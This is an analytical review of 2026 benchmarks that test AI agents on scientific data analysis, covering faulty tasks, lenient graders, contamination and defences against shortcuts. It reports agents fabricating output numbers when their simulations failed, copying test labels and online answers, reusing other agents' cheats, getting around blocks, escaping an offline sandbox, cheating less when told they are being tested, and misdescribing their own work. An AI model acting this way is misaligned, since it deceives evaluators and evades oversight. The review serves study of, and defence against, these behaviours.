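An agent in BixBench3 follows a plan written for it, whereas in *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, March 2026) it has to find the plan in a paper. The benchmark uses 30 physics papers collected through more than 20 research groups at Peking University. The agent reads a paper, writes the code from scratch, runs it and saves the numbers behind the paper's figures. Much of this work is simulation rather than analysis of measured data, but it has the same long chain of steps from method to result. Experts had already reproduced every paper and supplied the reference values.

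A grading agent bases 60% of the score on agreement with the reference numbers, 30% on correct code, and 5% each on understanding of the method and completeness of the files. The table shows four of the six combinations that Qiu and colleagues tested, with scores out of 100 averaged over three runs per task.

| Harness and model | Method | Code | Numbers | Completeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
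| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 78 | 43 | 21 | 92 | 34 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.3-Codex | 72 | 36 | 16 | 90 | 29 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.5 | 62 | 22 | 11 | 81 | 21 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5 | 51 | 19 | 11 | 67 | 18 |

The best agent usually described the method well and produced nearly all the files, but most of its numbers were wrong. No agent fully succeeded, which required scoring more than 90 out of 100 on all four measures. The main problem was the numbers, which scored 21 on average, though the standard is also strict enough that an agent with perfect numbers would fail if its code scored 85. The models tested are older than those at the top of the BixBench3 leaderboard, so these results describe the agents of early 2026.

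Small mistakes in the code often caused large errors in the results. In a task on ultrashort laser pulses, the agent left out one command that puts the output of a Fourier transform in the right order. This shifted the pulse by 500 femtoseconds, so the saved time window contained almost nothing. In a task on atomic nuclei, the agent solved a simpler equation than the paper's. It got the total binding energies and the radii roughly right, so a check of the binding energies alone would have missed the problem, but the energies of individual particles were off by 6 to 14 MeV, when the tolerance was 0.5 MeV.

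The agent also misread notation. One older paper on the force between quarks uses k for the string tension, a measure of that force. The agent mistook it for κ, which modern software uses to set the quarks' mass, and so mixed two incompatible descriptions of the same system.

Some of these failures may be partly due to gaps in the papers. Qiu and colleagues selected papers with self-contained descriptions, yet they report that agents went wrong where a paper left out starting values, step sizes or rules for when to stop. The experts managed without those details, but they knew the usual practices in their fields. The computers also had only 2 to 8 GB of memory, and time limits ranged from 13 minutes to six hours. Some agents ran out of memory by storing enormous tables of mostly zeros.

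In several tasks, the agent invented its results. It typically wrote a reasonable simulation, ran into an error or a slow calculation, and then filled the output files with values from a simple formula. In one case, the plotting scripts didn't use the simulation and instead drew exponential curves with hard-coded constants.

The instructions had forbidden making up numbers. Qiu and colleagues suggest that agents gradually forget their instructions during a long run. That may be true, but a simpler explanation is that an agent with a broken simulation and a list of required files has few other ways to finish. They could distinguish the two explanations by repeating the prohibition just before the agent saves its files. If the agent still made up numbers, forgetting wouldn't be the cause.

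### Finding the conclusion without a prescribed method

*Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, May 2026) presents SpatialBench-Long, a benchmark that leaves both the plan and the method to the agent. Its 24 tasks are based on four studies, three of cancer and one of ageing in the optic nerve. The data record which genes are active at each position in a piece of tissue. The agent receives the data, some background and a question, and has to reach a specific biological conclusion.

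In one task, lung tumours in mice were engineered so that their cells accumulated small, inherited DNA changes, which are more similar in closely related cells. The agent has to find the parts of the original tumour most closely related to its metastases and report which patterns of gene activity are stronger or weaker there. It must separate the tumours from the surrounding tissue, measure relatedness from the DNA changes instead of gene activity, mark out a connected region, and check the result in several slices of the same tumour. The accepted answer lists five stronger patterns, including one for low oxygen, and two weaker ones.

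Diks and colleagues used only conclusions that they could reliably reproduce from the data, which excluded many published claims. The agent chooses its answer from a fixed vocabulary, so a script can grade it consistently. But in the tumour task, the script rejects options that the paper describes as biologically plausible, so a few good analyses may fail.

Three combinations of model and harness tied for first, each with 8 passes in 72 runs (11%). Two used GPT-5.5 and one used Gemini 3.5 Flash. The 95% interval for that pass rate is 6% to 20%, so most of the 15 combinations can't be ranked with any confidence. Even the leaders passed at least two of their three attempts on only two of the 24 tasks. *scBench-Long* (2026) extends the design to single-cell data.

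The same company's SpatialBench tests shorter analysis steps. GPT-5.5 scored 57.6% on it, according to LatchBio's *New Frontier Models Are Faster, Not More Reliable, at Spatial Biology*. Four independent steps at that rate would all succeed 11% of the time (0.576⁴), the same as the rate for whole conclusions. The match is a coincidence, since the two benchmarks have different tasks and a whole conclusion may take more than four steps, but the calculation shows that ordinary error rates on short tasks are enough to produce very low success rates on long ones.

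Diks and colleagues also attribute failures to an accumulation of local mistakes. To look for this, they had four models grade 792 runs against rubrics that list the important decisions in each task. Runs that passed averaged 72% on the rubric and runs that failed averaged 46%, so failed runs often included a good part of the required work. Even among the 10% of runs with the highest rubric scores, only 34% gave the right final answer.

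The team then read 75 runs, chosen to include different kinds of success and failure. In 12, the agent missed something important in the description of the data, such as the labels for adult and aged animals in the optic nerve tasks, which the developers had deliberately swapped. In ten, the agent compared the wrong groups, and in six it relied on general biology or hints in the vocabulary instead of analysing the data. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models most often failed at the end, by picking the wrong answer from a nearly complete analysis. This pattern looks more like poor judgment at one difficult step than an accumulation of errors.

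Running time is a bad guide to how hard this work is. Koch and colleagues report that SpatialBench-Long tasks take agents between 2 and 45 minutes, compared with an average of nearly seven hours in BixBench3. The two benchmarks' pass rates measure different things, but the shorter tasks clearly aren't easier. Agents in BixBench3 spend much of their time processing enormous files by a known method, while agents in SpatialBench-Long have to make more of the decisions themselves.

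### Keeping track of a changing analysis

Scientists also change their minds during a study. The doctor might ask for the drug's effect, then ask to exclude patients under 18, then ask what would happen with a different definition of recovery, and finally ask to return to the original group. The agent has to remember which version of the analysis each request refers to.

*LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI on 68 tasks adapted from public notebooks on Kaggle, a website for data analysis. The tasks contain 2,225 requests in total, an average of 33 each, and files and variables carry over from one request to the next within a task. In an analysis of possible markets for Netflix, the 24th request is for the scores of the markets that currently rank highest, as they stood at the 12th request, before the analyst added a penalty.

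Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the five models, answering 48% of requests correctly, followed by GPT-5.4 with 44%, both from the first half of 2026. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first tenth of a task and the last.

Xu and colleagues attribute 52% to 69% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, to the length of the task. The most common kind was the cascade error, in which the agent handles the current request properly but starts from an earlier wrong result. Agents used the wrong version of earlier information more often than they forgot it. They also took fewer steps per request as a task went on, which may mean they checked less.

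The 47-point drop isn't all due to length, though. The opening requests mostly set up the analysis, while later ones more often involve combining or restoring earlier versions, which would be harder at any point. Using Zhao's method, Xu and colleagues could put the same request early in one version of a task and late in another to measure the effect of position alone.

Xu and colleagues tried to stop errors from spreading by restarting the computing environment partway through a task. This deleted the agent's variables but kept the conversation, so the agent had to rebuild what it needed. Accuracy after the restart rose slightly on tasks where the agent did badly or moderately well without one, and fell a lot on tasks where it did well. They conclude that a restart removes good work along with mistakes.

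That is plausible, but chance would produce part of the same pattern. They sorted the tasks by the agent's score without a restart, then compared the new result with that same score. An unusually bad or good run tends to be followed by a more typical one, with or without a restart. Repeating the tasks without a restart would show how much of the change is luck.

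## How often is the benchmark at fault and not the agent?

A benchmark counts every failed task against the agent, including tasks that nobody could pass by following the instruction. In five benchmarks audited since late 2025, researchers found faults in 8% to 34% of the tasks they examined. How much these faults change a score depends on how good the agent is and on whether the faults make the benchmark reject right answers or accept wrong ones.

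### When the parts of a task disagree

In one ScienceAgentBench task, the instruction names ecg_1000hz.csv as the heart recording to analyse, but the reference program reads a different file, bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv, so an agent that follows the instruction analyses the wrong recording. In another task, the agent has to save a ranked list of drugs as SMILES codes, strings of letters and symbols that describe a molecule's structure. The grader searches each line for names such as "Foscarnet", which no SMILES code contains. This appears to be the antiviral task that Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed both with and without expert notes. Claude's programs had errors, but a correct program that followed the instruction would have failed too.

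Both examples come from *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, in which Tu, Wang and colleagues sort benchmark defects into four categories.

| Where the fault is | What can go wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | It leaves out a choice, contradicts another part or asks for the impossible | The instruction names the wrong heart recording |
| Reference program | It uses the wrong method, data or output format | A ScienceAgentBench program calculates the wrong deforestation rate |
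| Grader | It checks the wrong thing, rejects valid formats or has a bad tolerance | The script looks for drug names instead of SMILES codes |
| Environment | Software, files or computing power are missing | A CORE-Bench task needs a dataset from a web address that no longer works |

These faults are hard to see because each part can look fine on its own. In the hospital task, the instruction might ask about recovery by day 30 while the reference program counts patients who recovered at any time. A doctor reading only the instruction or a programmer reading only the code would find nothing wrong. Tu and colleagues also blame developers' familiarity with their own solutions, which was a risk in ScienceAgentBench because the programs came before the instructions. The benchmark's expert reviewers missed both defects.

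Reference answers can also be wrong regardless of the instruction. Zanoli and colleagues found that some reference tables in their data engineering benchmark had duplicate rows, and others had values that no reasonable query could produce from the data.

### Using models to audit benchmarks

Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard, which gives a language model a task's reference program, grader, instruction and environment in a single request. The model looks for contradictions by checking each part in turn, merges reports that one repair would resolve, and rates each fault's severity and its own confidence. BenchGuard can also show the model an agent's program for the task, which may reveal, for example, that the grader's tolerance is too strict for a correct answer.

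ScienceAgentBench's developers confirmed 12 of the defects BenchGuard reported, each in a different one of the benchmark's 102 tasks. Seven were in instructions, four in reference programs and one in a grader. Five models working separately together found all 12 when they were also given an agent's programs. That doesn't show that BenchGuard is thorough, because all 12 were defects it had already found.

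BixBench-Verified-50 offers a better test. It contains 50 questions from BixBench, a benchmark of biological data analysis, and experts had already revised 17 of them. Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 issues, 21 of which were gaps or ambiguities in the instructions. Together, the five models identified 20 of the 24 in an audit that cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 13. The total of 20 depends on which model judges whether two descriptions refer to the same problem. With two other models as judges, the totals were 19 and 17.

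The list of 24 isn't fully independent either. The company Phylo made the 50-question subset, and four of the six people who wrote the BenchGuard paper work there. According to the paper, the experts made their revisions without using BenchGuard.

BenchGuard found 20 of the 24 known issues, or 83%. This figure does not measure precision, the share of BenchGuard's reports that describe real faults. A tool that flagged every line of every task would find all 24 issues but have very low precision.

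Tu and colleagues also calculate how often the models' reports at least partly matched an expert revision. The rate ranged from 56% to 83% depending on the model, but it covers only reports about the 17 tasks that the experts revised. The published rates imply that the five models made 163 such reports. The other 220 of their 383 reports concerned tasks that the experts did not revise. Of all 383 reports, 111 (29%) at least partly matched a revision.

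The precision could be higher than 29%, because the experts missed some faults. One task covers all the genes whose activity differs significantly, but its instruction doesn't mention that the reference program first drops two samples, KL3 and WL3. All five models reported this problem. The experts hadn't noted it, so the reports count as disagreements even though they are probably right.

Tu and colleagues sorted the 272 unmatched reports and judged 24, covering only five tasks, to be strong evidence of a contradiction. The problems reported include the dropped samples, a grader that removes the minus sign from an answer, and a range of accepted values with its limits reversed. Most of the other reports were general complaints about the grader, objections to defensible scientific choices, or requests for information that the agent already had. If only the matched reports and these 24 are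 right, BenchGuard's precision is about 35%. It would still be useful, since sorting the reports took less than an hour. The 24 reports also mean that up to five of the 50 "verified" questions may still be faulty, although nobody outside the team has confirmed this.

### What repairing ScienceAgentBench changed

Moussa and colleagues released a corrected version, ScienceAgentBench-Verified, alongside D3-Gym. They rewrote nine instructions and changed the reference program or its stored result for three other tasks. The new instruction for the drug ranking asks for names.

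Twelve faulty tasks out of 102 can change a score by at most 11.8 percentage points (12/102). For that to happen, an agent would have to fail all 12 before the repair and pass all 12 afterwards. An agent that normally solves 15% of tasks would be expected to solve about two of the repaired ones, so it would gain at most 1.8 points. One that normally solves 45% would gain up to 5.3 points.

The Qwen3 models gained very little. Before any training on D3-Gym, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 6.5% to 8.2%, the largest gain among the five models tested, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 14.7% to 15.0%.

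Some of these gains may not be real. Qwen3-4B's best-of-three score went from 6.9% to 7.3%. Seven tasks out of 102 is 6.9%. No whole number of tasks out of 102 gives 7.3%, but seven out of 96 does. The model probably solved seven tasks both times, and the second calculation left out six tasks. The same explanation fits Qwen3-32B, with 45 correct programs out of 306 and then 45 out of 300.

Stronger agents gained between one and three tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 35.3% to 38.2% with self-debugging and from 44.1% to 45.1% in Claude Code, and GPT-5.2 in Codex rose from 43.1% to 45.1%. These gains came mainly from rewording the instructions. Also correcting the reference programs and results typically changed a score by about one task at most.

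Results from a repaired version of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, suggest that such modest gains are normal. In *HLE-Verified* (2026), six models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on the revised questions, but by less on the whole exam because most questions hadn't changed. A 35-point gain on ScienceAgentBench's 12 repaired tasks would mean solving about four more.

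### From 17% to 90% on BixBench

The research organisation FutureHouse released BixBench in 2025 with 53 analysis scenarios and 296 questions, though later versions have 205 questions. The agent explores a biological dataset, runs a multi-step analysis and answers in its own words, and a model compares the answer with the experts' solution. There is also a multiple-choice version. The original paper, *BixBench* (Mitchener, Laurent and colleagues, 2025), reported that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached at most 17% on the open questions and did no better than chance on multiple choice.

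A year later, the best published scores were about 90%, but these were on the 50-question subset. *Evaluating AI Agents in Biology* (Phylo, 2026) describes how the company made the subset after testing four agents on the full benchmark and examining their failures. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that didn't specify whether "benign" genetic variants should include those labelled "likely benign". Some reference answers were wrong, including one from an analysis that ran DESeq2, a program that expects raw counts, on normalised data. Phylo removed some questions, reworded others and corrected some answers, then retested the same four agents.

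| Agent | Full BixBench | Verified-50 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomni Lab (Phylo's own) | 52.2% | 88.7% | +36.5 |
| Edison Analysis | 42.4% | 78.0% | +35.6 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 39.5% | 65.3% | +25.8 |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, GPT-5.2 | 38.5% | 61.3% | +22.8 |

Since the agents stayed the same, the last column shows the effect of changing the questions. Phylo attributes it to faults in the original benchmark, but dropping questions also affects the scores. Only 17 of the 50 questions differ from the originals, so the revisions alone could add at most 34 points. Two agents gained more than that. Either the remaining questions must have been easier for them than the full set, or the agents were lucky, which is quite possible with 50 questions. Running the agents on the original wording of the same 50 questions would separate the effect of the repairs from that of the selection.

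Phylo also had an interest in the result, because it decided which questions were faulty after seeing where its own agent had failed. That could have biased the subset in Biomni Lab's favour. But Edison's agent gained almost as much, so such bias probably isn't the main reason for the rise.

The first score of 90% with a primary source comes from K-Dense, whose own agent answered 45 of the 50 questions correctly. The standard 95% confidence interval for that score is 79% to 96%, so the score is not evidence that K-Dense's agent is better than Biomni Lab.

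With Biomni Lab as the example, the whole rise splits into two roughly equal parts. The increase from 17% to 52.2% on the full benchmark reflects better models and harnesses, apart from any effect of the cut from 296 to 205 questions. The increase from 52.2% to 88.7% reflects the change of questions.

Claude Code's scores give a different split. In February 2026, it scored 39.5% on the full benchmark and 65.3% on the subset. Wizwand's leaderboard, *Quantitative reasoning and autonomous analysis on BixBench-Verified-50 Full set*, listed it at 90% in May. If that figure is accurate, the change of questions accounts for 26 of the 73 points and better agents account for the other 47.

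Neither split is exact, because an agent can fail a question for both reasons. GPT-4o would have failed many of the repaired questions anyway, so the repairs would have raised its score in 2025 much less than they raised Biomni Lab's.

Another reason to be careful with a score of 90% is that scores can depend on the answer format. In bio-xyz's *bio-benchmark*, one system scored 71.3% on the subset's open questions and 90.0% when it could choose from a list of answers. The same developers' earlier system showed a similar gap on the uncorrected benchmark, scoring 48.8% with open answers and 64.4% with multiple choice (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking the AI Scientist*).

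The other BixBench questions still have problems. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) describes a manual audit of all 205 tasks, which found that they can't be divided neatly into correct and incorrect ones. For example, a question about genes that change "across all comparisons" could refer to every comparison or to at least one. Some reference answers no longer match a fresh run of the analysis. Changes in software or public databases also cause disagreement, so a benchmark can become faulty without anybody editing it.

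### Why faults matter more as agents improve

CORE-Bench is the clearest case of a benchmark whose faults began to matter as agents neared the top score. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the benchmark developers' own harness. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Nicholas Carlini then ran the same model in Claude Code, where it scored 78%. Regrading raised this to 95%, and the developers declared the benchmark solved.

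The new harness, Claude Code, therefore added about 36 points and the corrections about 18. But the older Opus 4.1 scored lower with Claude Code (42%) than with CORE-Agent (51%). The developers don't know why, but they suggest that newer Claude models may be better tuned to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may hinder capable models.

The percentages correspond to 35 of 45 tasks before the corrections and 42 of 44 afterwards, so only two of Opus 4.5's ten original failures were its own fault.

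A simple formula shows how this share depends on the agent's ability. If b is the share of tasks that nobody can pass as written, and a is the agent's success rate on the sound tasks, then:

share of failures caused by the benchmark = b / (b + (1 − b)(1 − a))

The table uses ScienceAgentBench's figure of 12 faulty tasks out of 102 and assumes that every agent fails all 12.

| Success rate on sound tasks | Share of failures caused by the benchmark |
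|---|---|
| 15% | 14% |
| 50% | 21% |
| 95% | 73% |

The assumption is too pessimistic for ScienceAgentBench, where repairing the tasks changed scores less than the assumption implies. But the general pattern explains why a benchmark can work well for a year and then become misleading, even though the benchmark itself is no worse. It also means the last few points on a leaderboard are the least trustworthy.

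The manual corrections can also distort a ranking. On the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard, only Opus 4.5 in Claude Code has a manually corrected score. The next agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same harness, is listed at 62% under the original grading. Some of Sonnet's failures may also have been grading errors, so the fair comparison is with Opus's uncorrected score of 78%.

The "solved" task is fairly narrow. The developers chose papers whose code runs in under 45 minutes, and the agent has to reproduce only some of each paper's results. They also kept a second set of papers private and planned to use it once an agent passed 80%.

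### Graders that accept wrong work

The corrections to CORE-Bench raised the score because the developers were looking for correct answers that the grader had rejected. People notice when a capable agent fails, but they have little reason to investigate when it passes.

In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of mistake. Veritas is a system that writes graders automatically, and the team needed reliable official graders to compare its graders with. To test a grader, they ran it on outputs whose correctness they could establish separately. It should pass a reference solution and any harmless variation on it, but fail an empty attempt or a solution with an important part removed or altered.

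An audit tested the graders for 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark whose tasks range from data engineering to physics simulation. For 27 of them (33%), a test run confirmed that the grader accepted wrong work or rejected correct work. Before the test runs, a language model read the graders' code and suggested possible faults. A second model tried to refute these, and 158 remained. Of the 158, 91 would make the grader too lenient and 29 too strict. Most of the others were missing checks or crashes.

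One of the lenient graders checks a survival analysis, which estimates how long patients live after a diagnosis or treatment. It searches the agent's program for five text patterns, and a single line that never runs can contain them all. The grader passed a solution that had replaced the patients' survival times with random numbers.

Another grader checks an agent's list of genes whose activity differs between two groups. It is meant to measure precision, but it checks only the genes that really differ. Suppose 100 genes differ and an agent lists those 100 along with 900 others. The list's precision is 10%, but the grader deducts nothing for the 900 mistakes. A biologist who used the list would waste a lot of laboratory time.

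Terminal-Bench-Science did better. The reference solution worked fully in the team's own set-up for 40 of its 70 tasks, and the team could complete the tests for 39 of those. On three of the 39 (8%), the grader accepted an altered output that broke one of the task's requirements. The alterations were generic, such as emptying a file or multiplying a number by ten, so they could easily have missed subtler faults. The official tests for one task, locating damage on a metal plate, include a check against a program that always answers with the centre of the plate. More graders should have a check like this.

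The graders that Veritas writes are too strict. On Terminal-Bench, a set of general command-line tasks, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Replacing a lenient official grader with an automatic one could therefore lead to correct solutions being rejected instead of wrong ones being accepted.

Regrading only an agent's failed tasks can't lower its score. Suppose an agent passes 60 tasks out of 100, but 9 of those passes and 12 of the 40 failures were graded wrongly. Its true score is 63. Developers who regraded only the failures would report 72, which is further from the truth than the original 60. To detect this, they would also have to regrade a random sample of the passes.

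## Can an agent score well without doing the analysis?

A lenient grader can pass a wrong analysis that an agent did in good faith. Even with a perfect grader, an agent can pass without attempting the analysis if it gets the right answer from somewhere else. Suppose the hospital's doctors published their study with the patient data and their code, and a benchmark's developers turned it into a task. The table lists four ways an agent could pass that task without comparing any patients.

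| Source of the pass | What the agent does on the hospital task | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Writes down a gain of 10 points, because the study was in the model's training material | Usually none |
| The internet | Finds the paper and copies the figure from its abstract | Searches and page visits |
| Files not meant for the agent | Opens the reference result or the report from an earlier run | A record of opened files |
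| A weak grader | Saves a file that satisfies the script's checks but has no analysis behind it | The program itself |

Researchers call these shortcuts. Answering from memory depends on contamination, the presence of a task's data, code or answer in a model's training material.

Contamination is hard to distinguish from ordinary expertise, because a model that learned from published code to adjust for severity can save the same file on this task as one that only memorized the number 10. Unlike knowing how to adjust for severity, memorizing that number won't help with the next hospital's data.

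### Why published papers are a risky source of tasks

Benchmark developers need data and code to build a task, so they look for papers that come with both. A model's training data could include the same data and code, along with the paper's conclusion. This is especially likely for popular datasets. ClinTox, for example, comes with a widely used chemistry package, so public programs tend to load it with the same few lines of code.

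An agent with internet access may be able to look up a benchmark's answers even if it hasn't memorized them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.6 doing this on BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decoded the answers online. A scientific dataset with distinctive column names would probably be easier to trace to its source than a BrowseComp question.

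An easy way to check whether a model remembers the answer is to run it without the data, as Majumder and colleagues did for DiscoveryBench. This check can't detect a model that remembers the answer only once it sees the data.

### ScienceAgentBench's two protections

In early trials of ScienceAgentBench, Chen and colleagues noticed that some agents read the correct test labels and submitted them as predictions, without training a model. In response, they removed five random data points from each test set. For tasks that involve training a model, they also made a new split of the data into training and test sets, and replaced the test labels in the agent's copy with a dummy value such as −1, so that only the grader had the real labels.

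Suppose the ClinTox test set had 150 drugs before the removal and 145 after it. A memorised program would probably call the chemistry package's loading function, which fetches the original data. It would save 150 predictions instead of the required 145, and many would be for the wrong drugs because of the new split. An agent that copied the label column would predict −1 for every drug, which is no better than guessing, so it would fail.

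| Shortcut | Does removing five points stop it? | Does replacing the labels stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Running memorised code that loads the original data | Yes | No, though the new split helps |
| Copying labels from the supplied files | No | Yes |
| Finding the original labels online | No | No |
| Remembering a published result | Rarely | No |
| Remembering the benchmark's own reference program | No | No |

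The labels of public datasets are still available online, so an agent with a web browser, like the one in OpenHands, could look them up for the 145 drugs and submit perfect predictions.

Removing five data points also does little to stop an agent from passing with a remembered result. If the developers removed five random patients from the hospital's table of 400, the correct answer would typically move by about half a point, so a grader with a tolerance of one point would still usually accept the published figure of 10. To catch a remembered answer, developers have to change the data enough to change the conclusion, and then the task no longer reproduces a real finding.

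The protection against memorised code could also eventually stop working. The reference programs were written to load the altered files, so a model trained on those programs would load the files correctly too.

Chen and colleagues skipped the removal where it would have damaged the data, for example by leaving a hole in a map. They say the two changes effectively reduce both problems and illustrate this with a case study. A count of shortcuts before and after the changes would be stronger evidence. Still, in their comparison of nine benchmarks, only theirs and SciCode had any protection of this kind.

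The changes can also cause errors for an honest agent that uses a package's standard loading function, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did in the antiviral task. Scientists routinely use such functions, but the agent had a preview of the supplied files, so it's fair to expect its program to read them.

### Agents that read earlier runs

An agent can also find answers that other agents left behind. Rowstron and Chadha (2026) describe this problem at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, in *An AI Scientist Benchmark*. They built Albert, a harness in which several agents propose hypotheses, choose experiments and run them with simulated instruments. The agents explore five invented worlds, including one for chemistry and one for ecology, each with about five hidden rules that differ from those on Earth. A model can't recall these rules from a textbook, so it has to discover them by experiment.

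In early runs, some agents found old logs or shared folders and tried to read what previous attempts had discovered. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating in a moral sense, because old logs are useful evidence and a scientist would read them too. But it spoils the measurement, because ARIA runs each model three times in each world and reports the best run. A model that finds two new rules per run should have a best score of two out of five, but if each run can build on the last, the third could submit all five. ARIA now isolates the runs and restricts what agents can remember between them.

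Rowstron and Chadha don't report how often agents looked for old logs or how much it raised their scores. Even with isolation, agents lose no points for wrong rules, so an agent could list many guesses and get credit for the few that were right.

Agents can also learn to cheat from records of old runs. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", so developers can't make old logs safe just by marking the bad runs as failures. On a new problem with no earlier submissions to read, 70% of the agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

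### What other defences cost

| Defence | What it mainly stops | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No internet access | Looking up answers | Memory, stray files, weak graders | Agents can't read documentation or install missing software |
| Simulated data | Remembering or looking up a published result | Stray files, weak graders | Less realistic data |
| Private test set | Learning the task's own solution | Knowledge of the paper it came from | Outsiders can't check the tasks |
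| Fresh tasks | Memory, until models train on newer material | Looking up the source | Constant work, and scores that are hard to compare over time |
| Separate grading environment | Reading or changing the grader's files | Memory, lookup, weak checks | More engineering |
| Trial runs by agents told to cheat | Shortcuts that those agents find | Shortcuts that only a later model finds | Computing time and people to read the runs |

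Cutting off the internet can make a task impossible. In SciWorkBench's task on electron microscope images, the agent couldn't install the tools it needed. Princeton's *SciConBench* instead lets agents search the web to answer medical questions, but blocks the expert review that contains the answer and other pages that reveal it. The developers also add newly published reviews every month and report scores on these alongside scores on a fixed set. A model that did much better on the old questions than on new ones of similar difficulty would probably be contaminated. The benchmark tests how well agents combine published findings, not how they analyse data, but the same filter would suit many data analysis tasks.

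Blocking an action doesn't always stop an agent. MIRI reports that when the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, agents tried other commands to get around the block. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from an environment that was supposed to be offline. That test rewards skill at breaking into systems, so an escape is much less likely during an ordinary data analysis.

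Private tasks involve the most difficult compromise. ARIA doesn't publish the rules of its worlds because a future model could learn them, so outsiders can't check that the rules are discoverable. A private benchmark may have as many faulty tasks as the public ones researchers have audited, but far fewer people can notice them. Developers can keep some problems private and publish the rest, as with the 50 GeneBench-Pro problems that Artificial Analysis holds. They could also let an outside team audit the private part under a confidentiality agreement. A private task based on an open paper is still exposed, because an agent may already know the paper.

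A separate grading environment seems almost always worth having. The agent submits its files, and the grader runs on another machine that holds the reference answers. Developers can also monitor the agent. In a benchmark of machine-learning tasks, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) start each run in a fresh workspace and record which files the agent opens and what it changes. These records let them distinguish an agent that tampers with the scoring from one that reads the test data during training, but can't show whether a model remembered the answer.

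Trial runs are most useful when the grader is weak. A simple trial submits something that can't be a real analysis, as the tests for the metal plate task in Terminal-Bench-Science do. An agent told to pass by any means will try more possibilities. If it passes without doing the analysis, the developers can fix the task before release.

### How often do leading agents cheat?

The newest broad measurement is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary.

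The last column of the table is a rough calculation of what these rates could do to a benchmark score. If an agent honestly solves a share h of tasks, takes a shortcut on a share c of the rest, and the grader accepts a share g of those shortcuts, then:

reported score = h + (1 − h) × c × g

The column assumes that h is 40%, g is 50% and c is the rate Gray Swan measured.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Points added to an honest score of 40 |
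|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 0.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 1.2 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | 4.2 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 5.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 15.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 18.8 |

Shortcuts at these rates would hardly matter for the models at the top, but they could completely change the ranking of those at the bottom. Small differences mean little, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

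These rates may not carry over to scientific analysis. Gray Swan describes the scenarios as ordinary tasks and gives no separate figure for research. In one of them, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, which has little to do with whether an agent would copy test labels. The rates also don't measure contamination, because a model that remembers an answer may not break any rule.

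NatureBench is more relevant. Its judge rejected 14% of GPT-5.5's runs for shortcuts but none of Claude Opus 4.6's. Yet MIRI cites a finding by METR that Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark. The two figures measure different things, and NatureBench's judge was also a Claude model, but a gap that large suggests cheating depends at least as much on the task as on the model.

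The prompt can also affect how often an agent cheats. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment in an environment designed to tempt models to take a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 often recognises tests without being told, its measured rates could be lower than its rates in real research. On a wider set of such environments, peralice found cheating in about 10% of Fable 5.2's runs and 30% of Opus 5.5's, although the two models tie in Gray Swan's results.

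Asking the agent whether it cheated isn't a reliable check. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) describes the institute's cybersecurity tests, in which every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. When asked, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. When one task was accidentally impossible to solve, the agent tried to get into the institute's own testing systems. Faulty tasks in data analysis benchmarks might also lead agents to take shortcuts.

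A second model can catch the clearest cases. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that model judges were highly effective at spotting unambiguous cheating on programming problems, and that extra hidden tests added very little. But peralice at first mistook real cheating by Fable 5.2 for judge errors, because Fable had misdescribed its own solutions.

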